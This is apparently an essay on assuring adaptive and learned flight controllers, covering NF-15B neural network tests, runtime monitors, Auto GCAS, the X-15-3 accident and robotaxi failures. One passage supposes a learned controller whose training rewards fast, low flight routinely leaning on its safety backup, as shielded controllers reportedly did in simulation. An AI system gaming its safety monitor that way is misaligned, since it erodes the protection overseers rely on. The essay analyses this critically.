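Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, use such an analysis to derive update laws for this kind of controller. The argument is easiest to follow with one weight. Let e be the target rate minus the actual rate, and let Z equal e. Suppose an ideal weight W\* would cancel all of the disturbance except a remainder no larger than ε, and let K be the strength of the ordinary feedback. Write W̃ for W − W\* and take V = ½e² + W̃²/2G. The terms containing B cancel, which leaves

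V̇ ≤ −|e| · (K|e| + LW̃W − ε)

V falls if the weight is far from its ideal value, because W̃W is then large and positive. V also falls if the tracking error is large, because LW̃W can never be lower than −LW\*²/4. With K = 2, L = 0.5, W\* = 1 and ε = 0.1, V can rise only while the tracking error is below about 0.11 and the weight is within about 1.2 of its ideal value, so neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit.

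The theorem guarantees that errors and weights stay bounded, but it doesn't rule out a steady side-to-side rocking of the aircraft, because the errors in that motion are bounded too. The one-weight argument also leaves out the 50 to 62.5 millisecond delay between the network's computer and the flight computers, and the pilot's reactions to what the network does.

A computer can check proofs of this kind. Tiwari verified a similar adaptive flight controller by writing the assumptions and guarantees as templates with blanks, then using an algebra program to fill in the blanks. This method makes the assumptions explicit, but engineers still have to find out whether a damaged aircraft satisfies them.

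### A monitor that acted too late

The NF-15B's flight computers had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single processor. The team mainly feared a "hardover", in which a fault drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The Lyapunov proof doesn't cover a broken processor, so the team put monitors in the flight computers and used the conventional control system as the backup.

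*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the first monitor, which disconnected the network if the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles, rotation rates or accelerations. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit, even though the response was unacceptable.

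In pitch, the monitor made the same mistake as one that lets a car reach the wall before braking.

NASA's replacement, the "floating limiter", watches the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion. It works like this:

1. A window surrounds the current command. Inside it, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window drifts slowly to re-centre itself on the command, so the network can still build up a large correction over time.
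3. If the command runs into the edge of the window, the limiter holds it to the edge's slow drift and tells the network to stop learning.
4. If the command keeps pushing against the edge, or crosses a fixed outer limit, the flight computers disconnect the network.

In pitch, the edge drifted by at most 90 degrees per second squared each second, and the limiter allowed a command to stay at the edge for a tenth of a second before disconnection. A runaway command could therefore move the edge by only 9 degrees per second squared, while the outer limit was 300.

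This held the excursion in the simulated hardover to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, which added a canard failure, the excursion peaked at 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. The load on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80% of its design limit with the limiter and exceeded 200% without it.

The team repeated the hardover at half-second intervals through each manoeuvre to look for weak moments, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In a few runs, the limiter disconnected the network needlessly, sometimes within a few computing cycles of engagement. This happened mostly with the most severe simulated damage, when the network had most to correct. Many of these runs used pre-programmed stick movements, and the problem went away when the team substituted recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the damage. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight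 Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that in flight, the limiter caused no needless disconnections during normal flying but a few during aggressive flying.

The limiter's drift rates depended on the type and size of the failure, and they changed as the failure took effect. The flight computers could choose the right settings because they had created the failure themselves. The limiter would lack this advantage after real damage, even though the network was supposed to cope with unknown damage.

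### Two pilots and a jammed tail

The stabilators, the two halves of the tail, provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch and roll. When the flight computers froze the left one, pulling the stick back produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and a 7 indicates major deficiencies. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for holding position precisely:

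| Left stabilator frozen | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

With no failure and no network, both pilots gave a 2.

With the network on, the aircraft's measured response to pitch commands was generally closer to what the designers intended. In one case the network also cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and pilot A called the aircraft less sluggish. But pilot B's pitch ratings were never better with the network on, and the two ratings of 7 came from rolling oscillations that he hadn't experienced with it off. In these *pilot-induced oscillations*, the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it going,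 much as late corrections destabilised the Rohrs plant.

The network also had mixed results in a harder task, keeping a gun sight on an aircraft in a 3 g turn. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, pilot A's rating for bringing the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3. With it frozen 2 degrees from that position, pilot B's pitch rating for the same manoeuvre worsened from 2 to 5.

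Pilots also learn, which makes all these ratings hard to interpret. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same failure and no network. He had become used to the failure, and the improvement is as large as most of the differences in the table. The team found that pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This also changed the network's training data, because pitch and roll movements now occurred together.

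Earlier simulations had looked more encouraging. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues reported that the network reduced one unwanted effect of the jammed tail by about 40% during rolls. They used fixed stick movements to compare runs fairly, but such movements can't produce a pilot-induced oscillation.

### Why the network did not correct the roll

After the flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The largest cause of the strange roll response was a weight of 0.33 that fed roll information into the pitch control. Setting it to zero made the roll more normal but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that the controller had learned to remove.

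A better remedy was to strengthen a different weight, in the roll network, from −0.15 to −0.5. This restored the desired roll response with no apparent drawback, and −0.5 was within the permitted range. The network's dead zones, which stop learning when errors are small, prevented this change. The designers had simulated moderately aggressive flying in a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw. The roll errors during the oscillation were smaller than the dead zone, so the weight barely changed.

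The dead zones, meant to prevent harmful drift, also prevented useful learning. Smaller dead zones would have let the network respond to the oscillation but could have made the network too sensitive.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper problem when they redesigned the network. One of its inputs was the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which comes from the same tracking error as the learning signal. If this input B is roughly cZ, where Z is the learning signal and c is positive, then ZB is roughly cZ², which is never negative, so the weight keeps moving in one direction. The damping, set by L, stops it only when its size reaches c|Z|/L, and that limit rises as the errors grow. Large weights combined with the delay in the system cause oscillations, which increase the errors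 and therefore the weights. The designers had chosen large dead zones partly to contain this growth.

The redesigned network no longer used that input. It had one dead zone per axis instead of one for each input, learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, and let unused weights decay. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the largest roll-rate error in a test manoeuvre was 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without a network and about the same or worse with the first network. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 with no network, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. Burken, Hanson and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

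The same Lyapunov guarantee was cited for both designs, although pilots rated one network worse than no network and the other better. The two networks could not be told apart by the theorem alone.

### Weights that did not settle

The first network did better when engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch by reversing and strengthening the canards' response to the angle of the airflow. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how much the pitch feedback could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. In the most severe condition that the team flew with the network on, the limit was about 44%, compared with about 18% without the network.

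However, the weights kept changing. When a pilot repeated a manoeuvre with increasingly fast stick movements, the network went on strengthening the feedback, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft's response moved closer to the reference model, but the margin against fast oscillations shrank. If this had continued, the controller might have started to shake the aircraft's structure. The network did not measure that margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations appeared.

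The flight data describe the controller at certain moments. Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their average values. This method would not have revealed the instability in the Rohrs example, but Bosworth compared some of the calculated responses with direct measurements and judged the approximation reasonable for these flights.

### Simple and complex learning on an F/A-18

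NASA later tested whether simpler learning would be easier to trust. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, compared four controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter:

- a conventional controller that did not learn
- a simple one with, in effect, one learned parameter each for pitch and roll
- a damped one, which added the optimal control modification that Nguyen had proposed and slowed learning during large motions
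- a disturbance-learning one, which added one more parameter per axis to the damped version

The team chose a single speed and altitude, 240 knots and 25,000 feet, at which no unexpected combination of surface movements could overload the structure and the aircraft had room to recover from a loss of control. Limiting where the aircraft flew provided some of the protection that the floating limiter had provided on the NF-15B.

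All three learning controllers followed the reference model more closely than the conventional one when the team simulated severe losses of pitch or roll damping. Pilots rated the three similarly. Better tracking didn't always mean better handling. With reduced pitch damping, the damped controller tracked about as well as the conventional one did on a healthy aircraft, but the same pilot rated the damped controller worse, giving it a 5 and the conventional one a 2.

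The damped controller also caused a severe rolling oscillation. While the pilot was flying close behind another aircraft, the swirling air from that aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one wing. The controller responded as if its roll parameter were wrong. The parameter started at the value that cancelled the simulated damage, then moved through zero to the opposite value, which doubled the effect of the damage. Rohrs and colleagues described this kind of drift. Nguyen's damping term limits such drift in theory, but it didn't prevent this oscillation. Hanson and colleagues recommend filtering out steady signals before they reach the roll controller, as they had already done for pitch.

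The disturbance-learning controller had the most consistently good ratings on the damaged aircraft but made the undamaged one handle worse. Its extra parameter oscillated during aggressive flying and changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. On the undamaged aircraft, one pilot rated it 5 for bringing the sight onto a target.

The simple controller improved handling slightly and showed no significant side effects in flight. This was surprising because in early simulations it had sometimes learned too much and become unstable. Those simulations included rapid commands and kinds of damage that its parameters could not represent, so the flight results don't show that the problem had gone away.

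### Following a taxiway by camera

In the fighter tests, the learned component received measurements such as rotation rates. TaxiNet instead uses pictures to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why the usual approval methods don't suit a network like this. Developers of aviation software have to show that their code contains no unintended functions, partly by tracing it back to requirements. In a learned component, nothing in the source code corresponds to a particular design decision, so tracing can't reveal an unintended function.

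Collins Aerospace therefore put monitors around the network. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* lists several different monitors, a formal model of how the parts fit together, and critical components that software tools generated from formal specifications. The demonstration used Boeing's taxiing system and a learned component with a simulated defect. Collins reports that the monitors intervened and kept the system safe.

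Using different monitors makes sense because one might catch an error that another misses. But a planted defect tests whether the monitoring system responds when its designers know what to look for, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the system would miss errors that nobody planted.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, analysed TaxiNet at design time. Because nobody can write an equation for everything a camera might see, they replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another, measured on a set of images. They then used a verification program to calculate the probability of unsafe movement from the table.

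This approach suits a network that changes between uses, since engineers can measure a new table after each update and repeat the calculation. But rain or low sun could make the table wrong even if the network hasn't changed. Errors in successive pictures may also share a cause. If the network is wrong on 10% of pictures and the errors are independent, the probability of three errors in a row is 1 in 1,000. If one long shadow causes all three, the probability could be close to 1 in 10.

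### Changing the software between flights

The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Learned agents have controlled the whole aircraft in flight, including in mock dogfights. A safety system compares the aircraft's state and commands with preset limits and can return control to the ordinary F-16 flight controls. Safety pilots on board can also take over.

The first such flights took place in December 2022. In September 2023, an agent flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots did not have to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

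This is the benefit Simplex is meant to provide, since the limits, the backup and the pilots stayed in place. But the agents learned between flights, so these tests provide little evidence about a controller that changes its own weights during flight.

The limits also have to cover the right dangers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies a formal hazard analysis to a learned autopilot for formation flight, which uses runtime assurance to avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Such an analysis can identify constraints that designers would otherwise leave out. The NF-15B team left out such a constraint, and its first monitor failed to limit the roll hardover.

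### What a few flights can establish

One flight can disprove a general claim. Pilot B's two ratings of 7 showed that adaptation did not always help, and when the F/A-18 flew into disturbed air, it revealed a failure that might not have appeared in a hundred flights at a wider spacing. Because the teams recorded the weights and control signals, they could trace each problem to a cause and propose a repair.

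A few good flights are weak evidence of safety. After 21 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the same software and similar conditions throughout, but the X-62A's software kept changing. If a monitor stays the same, evidence about it can accumulate across updates to the agent, although each new agent may test it in different ways.

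Flight tests can also be used to check the simulators that supply most of the other evidence. Larson and colleagues fed recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements from an NF-15B flight into their simulator, and its responses closely matched the real ones, except for a very small yaw signal. Bomben and colleagues, however, found that the canard failures were milder in flight than the simulator had predicted.

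The team also had to adjust its model of the loads on the aircraft's structure after comparing it with flight measurements. The team had wanted to use the model as an onboard monitor but dropped the idea because the flight computer had too little memory. If the model had fit, the flights would have begun with a monitor that needed correcting, and each correction would have required new flight software and another round of tests.

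The published results for the hardover, the fault that the floating limiter was built to stop, come from simulation. Causing a hardover in flight could have broken the aircraft if the limiter had failed. The flights support the 2.3 g figure only indirectly, by showing that the simulator was accurate in much gentler manoeuvres.

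## Service records and accident investigations

The NF-15B's limiter never had to stop a real runaway command in flight. The best evidence from real emergencies comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It guards against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation, distraction or unconsciousness. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

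### When Auto GCAS takes control

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third shout and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

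In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller and an autopilot manoeuvre is the backup. The monitor repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
2. It compares that path, with a safety buffer, against a stored map of terrain heights.
3. If the path would meet the ground, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
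4. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The F-16's collision avoidance system uses only this one manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance and the computer has only one path to predict. Pilots also trust it because it matches what they learned in training. The design suits a fighter because a fighter has the power to climb steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source software of the same kind, explains that slower and less powerful aircraft need at least three options: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

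### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The software does nothing unless it can establish that taking over would make the aircraft safer.

"Do no harm" means Auto GCAS must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow or at too steep an angle to the airflow for the manoeuvre to be safe. "Do not interfere" means it must not activate during landings. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

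Much of the ranking follows from the fact that pilots can turn the system off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore accepted some missed detections to keep false alarms very rare. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes the same problem in light aircraft, whose pilots often ignore or disable terrain warnings.

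The designers still needed a definition of a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a measure called "time available", which reaches zero when an immediate recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded from the results that an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remained, so an automatic recovery that starts later than that doesn't count as a false alarm.

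Auto GCAS has to act inside that window, after an alert pilot would have reacted but before recovery becomes impossible. The student's F-16 lost at least 900 feet a second on average, or roughly 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path all have to fit within that distance.

LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations, which are unneeded but leave the aircraft safe, from erroneous ones, which can put a safe aircraft on course for a collision. They point out that every safety system has some chance of causing harm, which regulators have to weigh against the deaths it would prevent. A trial of a civil version produced few nuisance activations in 53 flights but exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Its 61.3 flight hours were far too few to measure how often a rare erroneous activation would occur.

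### Pilots and aircraft saved

The published totals differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, has at different times credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft and, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin gives the highest total, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The two higher counts are undated, and the most likely explanation for the differences is that the counts ended at different times. Every total has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets had two people on board.

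Counting an event as a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona case, Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. The student seems very unlikely to have woken in time without the automatic pull-up, but other cases may be less clear.

AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even with no failures, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22%. Supporting a claim of 98% would take about 150 successes in a row.

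A crash count is better evidence than a list of successes because it includes the failures. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the more than eight years after Auto GCAS was installed. Such crashes used to cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, so the change is striking even without a count of the hours flown.

Other forces are now buying such systems. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract for a system that can take over an F-16 from an unconscious pilot, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (December 2026).

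### Crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent

On 1 December 2014, a few months after the first Auto GCAS installations, an F-16 on a combat mission in the Middle East flew into the ground at night, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* classifies the crash as controlled flight into terrain. The claim of zero crashes can be right only if this aircraft did not yet have a working Auto GCAS, or if the count started after the crash.

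The crash also shows how much these accidents can vary. The aircraft descended gradually rather than diving, from 3,000 feet above sea level to ground at 1,680 feet in 32 seconds. That is about 41 feet a second, or about 60 feet in 1.5 seconds. The pilot pulled up hard only in the last second. The pilot was returning to base, and a gentle descent near an airfield can look very much like a landing, during which Auto GCAS must not intervene.

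In another crash, Auto GCAS failed along with the instruments the pilot needed. Cohen (2024) reports in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* that an F-16 crashed in a field after losing part of its electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the trouble began 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which showed the pilot the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the horizon. Investigators could not determine what caused the power failure.

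A third F-16 crashed into the Yellow Sea after its pilot ejected at 1,730 feet. Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* gives the main causes in its title. Under the "do no harm" rule, Auto GCAS should not act when its navigation data have failed, so it offers little protection in this kind of emergency. But a pilot who has lost the instruments in cloud is more likely to become disoriented, so the same failure can make Auto GCAS unavailable when it is needed more.

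### A human as the main controller

Auto GCAS backs up human pilots, not learning software. Its record is good evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work in service for years, but much weaker evidence about how often a learned controller would need to be overridden, or in what situations.

Pilots pass out and get distracted, but they don't want to hit the ground, and they aren't retrained overnight on new data from a whole fleet. After an update, a learned controller could start flying slowly at steep angles, where Auto GCAS must not act. If its training rewarded fast, low flight and didn't account for interventions, it might also use the backup routinely, as some of the shielded spacecraft controllers did in simulation. We can't tell from a dozen saves across a fleet of more than 600 aircraft how Auto GCAS would cope if it had to intervene that often in every flight.

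An aircraft flown entirely by software would need a new basis for the 1.5-second rule too, because the rule comes from the comfort of human pilots. It would also lack a safeguard the F-16 has, a pilot who can cancel a mistaken recovery if conscious.

### The X-15-3 and its self-adjusting gains

The controller of the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, changed itself in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how. The controller compared the pitch or roll rate the pilot wanted with the measured rate and multiplied the difference by a gain. A high gain made the aircraft follow the pilot closely, but too high a gain would make it oscillate. The controller therefore raised the gain until a slight oscillation began, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

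Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the signal that drove these changes:

y = |filtered control output| − threshold

The filter passed only frequencies near those at which the designers expected instability. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when y was negative. The method did not need an accurate model of the aircraft, which was a great advantage because the X-15 flew from thick air into space. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

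The method assumed that oscillation near one frequency meant that the gain was too high, and that no such oscillation meant that the gain could be raised. NASA found that neither was always true. The pilot's commands and other stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise above the level at which the system was stable, and the aircraft's motions then diverged because of mechanical nonlinearities and saturated electronics. The gain changer in effect monitored the controller's stability, and it could give false alarms and miss real instability.

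Adaptation also hid faults. Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed, because the duplicate channels, fail-safe monitors and changing gains compensated. NASA reasonably listed this under reliability, but it meant a pilot could be flying a damaged system without knowing it.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 made its last flight. Dydek and colleagues, drawing on an earlier reconstruction from radio transcripts, give this sequence:

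1. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control.
2. A planned rocking of the wings went too far, and the aircraft began to drift off its heading.
3. At its peak of 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It kept turning until it was at right angles to its path, then went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.
4. At 118,000 feet, the pilot, Major Michael Adams, got out of the spin but ended up in an upside-down dive.
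5. The adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation, which prevented any further recovery.
6. The aircraft broke apart under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and Adams died.

The oscillating controller probably deprived Adams of his last chance to recover, but it didn't start the accident. A monitor like the NF-15B's, which could disconnect the learning component, might have stopped the oscillation, but by then the aircraft was diving at nearly five times the speed of sound. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight to the electrical and instrument failures, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. They also blame the design of the link between the pilot and the machine.

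### A "provably correct" X-15 in simulation

Dydek and colleagues then examined how modern adaptive control would have performed. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-side control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With the original controller, the simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, paused near its peak and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had.

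They replaced the controller with one they call "provably correct". It starts from a conventional controller with gains calculated for many flight conditions, and adds a learned correction that makes the aircraft follow a reference model. Its Lyapunov proof allows for an unknown loss of control effectiveness. It also allows for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move. When a surface reaches its limit, some of the tracking error comes from the limit, not from wrong gains. The controller estimates that part, e_Δ, and learns only from the rest:

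e_u = e − e_Δ

This follows the same principle as Åström's advice about bad data. A controller that learned from the whole error might keep raising its gains to command movement that the surface couldn't make. In the simulated accident, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

That is a good result for the method, but Dydek and colleagues also say that with such a controller, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their simulation can't support that claim. The loss of control effectiveness is exactly the kind of fault that the proof allows for, and the researchers chose its size and timing without a flight recording. Their simulation did not show the excessive wing rocking or Adams's escape from the spin. As with the Rohrs counterexample, a proof covers only plants in the class that it assumes.

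The simulation also left out the pilot's confusion. In place of the pilot, an ordinary feedback loop steered towards the planned altitude and speed using correct measurements, so it couldn't misread an instrument or lose track of the heading. If Orr and colleagues are right about the displays, the new controller would have removed one cause of the accident and left another in place.

### Airliners with faulty sensors and silent computers

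Three airliner incidents involved software that did not learn and that engineers had tested to aviation standards. Each began with faulty equipment, which the software handled in a way its designers had not intended.

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up and climbed, its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the pilots received warnings of flying both too fast and too slowly. They disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, one accelerometer in the aircraft's motion-sensing unit had failed in 2001, and the unit had kept working without it for four years. The unit restarted on the assumption that no more than one accelerometer was faulty, and when a second one failed, a software error allowed it to use data from the first again. As on the X-15-3, redundancy had kept an earlier fault from causing trouble, so nobody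 had a pressing reason to repair it.

The Airbus A340 over Europe had also taken off with known faults in its two fuel computers, though Rushby notes that both still met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer in charge failed to keep two of the engines supplied with fuel, and the crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. The backup would start only if both computers reported failure, so the main system had to diagnose itself, with no independent monitor. A simple check on the fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines would have needed no information from either computer.

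On Qantas flight 72, in October 2008, the aircraft's stall protection caused harm. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A large angle of attack means that the aircraft is close to a stall, so the flight computers respond by pushing the nose down. To filter out spikes, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever a reading strayed too far from the others. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as real.

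This happened twice within three minutes. The first time, the nose dropped sharply enough to throw unbelted passengers and crew against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report. The pilots had not commanded either dive, and the aircraft had not been near a stall.

The filter worked against almost every other pattern of spikes. The investigators found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had pitched an A330 or A340 down. No test programme would have run long enough to find it by chance. Auto GCAS avoids some of this risk by not intervening when its data are doubtful, but a protection against stalling can't always do the same. If it switched off whenever one sensor gave bad data, it would be unavailable when a sensor fault led the crew into a real stall.

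### Robotaxis that moved or stopped at the wrong time

A robotaxi's backup usually stops the car, either where it is or at the side of the road, and neither is always safe.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. While she was trapped underneath, it began to pull over, a manoeuvre intended to clear the lane after certain collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

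Pulling over is sensible if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check that. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. The company estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, a million miles of testing would have had about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

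Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by staying put. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out over a wide area. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests rose so sharply that workers could not answer them all promptly, and some cars waited in the road.

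The remote workers were a backup, and there were enough of them only if the cars needed help at different times. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 workers can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200. Tests with one car at one dark junction wouldn't reveal this shortage, because it depends on how many cars ask at once.

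Waymo responded with an update that gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on the backup but transfers some decisions from a person to the software. Such an update changes both the main controller and the rule for calling the backup, so engineers can't rely on earlier evidence about either.

An update may also fail to fix the fault. In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district reported further cases after Waymo told it about a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. The failure was in ordinary driving, not in a backup, but it shows that a company's announcement of a fix is not evidence that it works.

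### Missing near misses and missing miles

Accident investigations are good at finding false assumptions, but they are a poor measure of how often those assumptions fail, because most failures do no harm and nobody investigates them. The 777's first accelerometer failure caused no accident for four years. Dark traffic lights had presumably made some Waymo cars wait before December 2025, but a short wait at one junction draws little attention. US federal rules require companies to report robotaxi crashes, but a car that blocks a road without hitting anything doesn't produce a crash report.

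Reports can also leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone relying on those reports would have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed the backup's failure.

Auto GCAS should be easier to study, since its requirements include recording data about every activation. But the published totals count saves and omit needless activations, the hours flown with the system switched off, and the times when a failed subsystem disabled it. Without those figures, nobody outside the programme can calculate how often an F-16 needs saving or how often the system is unavailable when one does. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance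 system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades, so a single running total will also combine the results of different versions.

The X-15 programme is unusual in that the numbers of flights are known. The adaptive controller flew on 65 of about 200 flights, and the programme's only fatal accident happened on one of those 65. Even if the adaptive controller had been exactly as safe as the fixed-gain ones, the accident would have had about a one in three chance of happening on a flight that used it, so one accident proves little about which is safer.

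## What regulators accept for systems that change after approval

Regulators usually have to decide whether to approve a system before it has a record in use. Their rules show which arguments they will act on, although a regulator can be too cautious or too trusting. In aviation, medicine and European product law, regulators have accepted planned updates more readily than learning during use.

### Why learned parameters do not fit aviation's software rules

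Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines that American and European regulators accept as a way to satisfy their regulations. They start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for the software, and write code that meets them. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, and they have to remove or justify any code that serves none.

They then test the code against the requirements. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "warn if the aircraft is low and descending", three tests are enough, one with the aircraft low and descending, one with it low but not descending, and one with it descending but not low.

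This kind of testing reveals very little about a neural network. The code that runs a network like those in ACAS Xu multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and checks whether each sum is positive. One input that makes some neurons active and others inactive can exercise almost every line. Retraining can replace all 13,000 parameters without changing the code, so the same tests would achieve full coverage on a good network and a useless one. Counting activated neurons instead of executed lines doesn't help much. Goodloe points out that activating every neuron is easy but not very meaningful.

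DO-178C allows numbers such as configuration settings to be stored separately from the code, but developers must verify that each number has the correct value, and nobody can say what the correct value of an individual neural network weight is.

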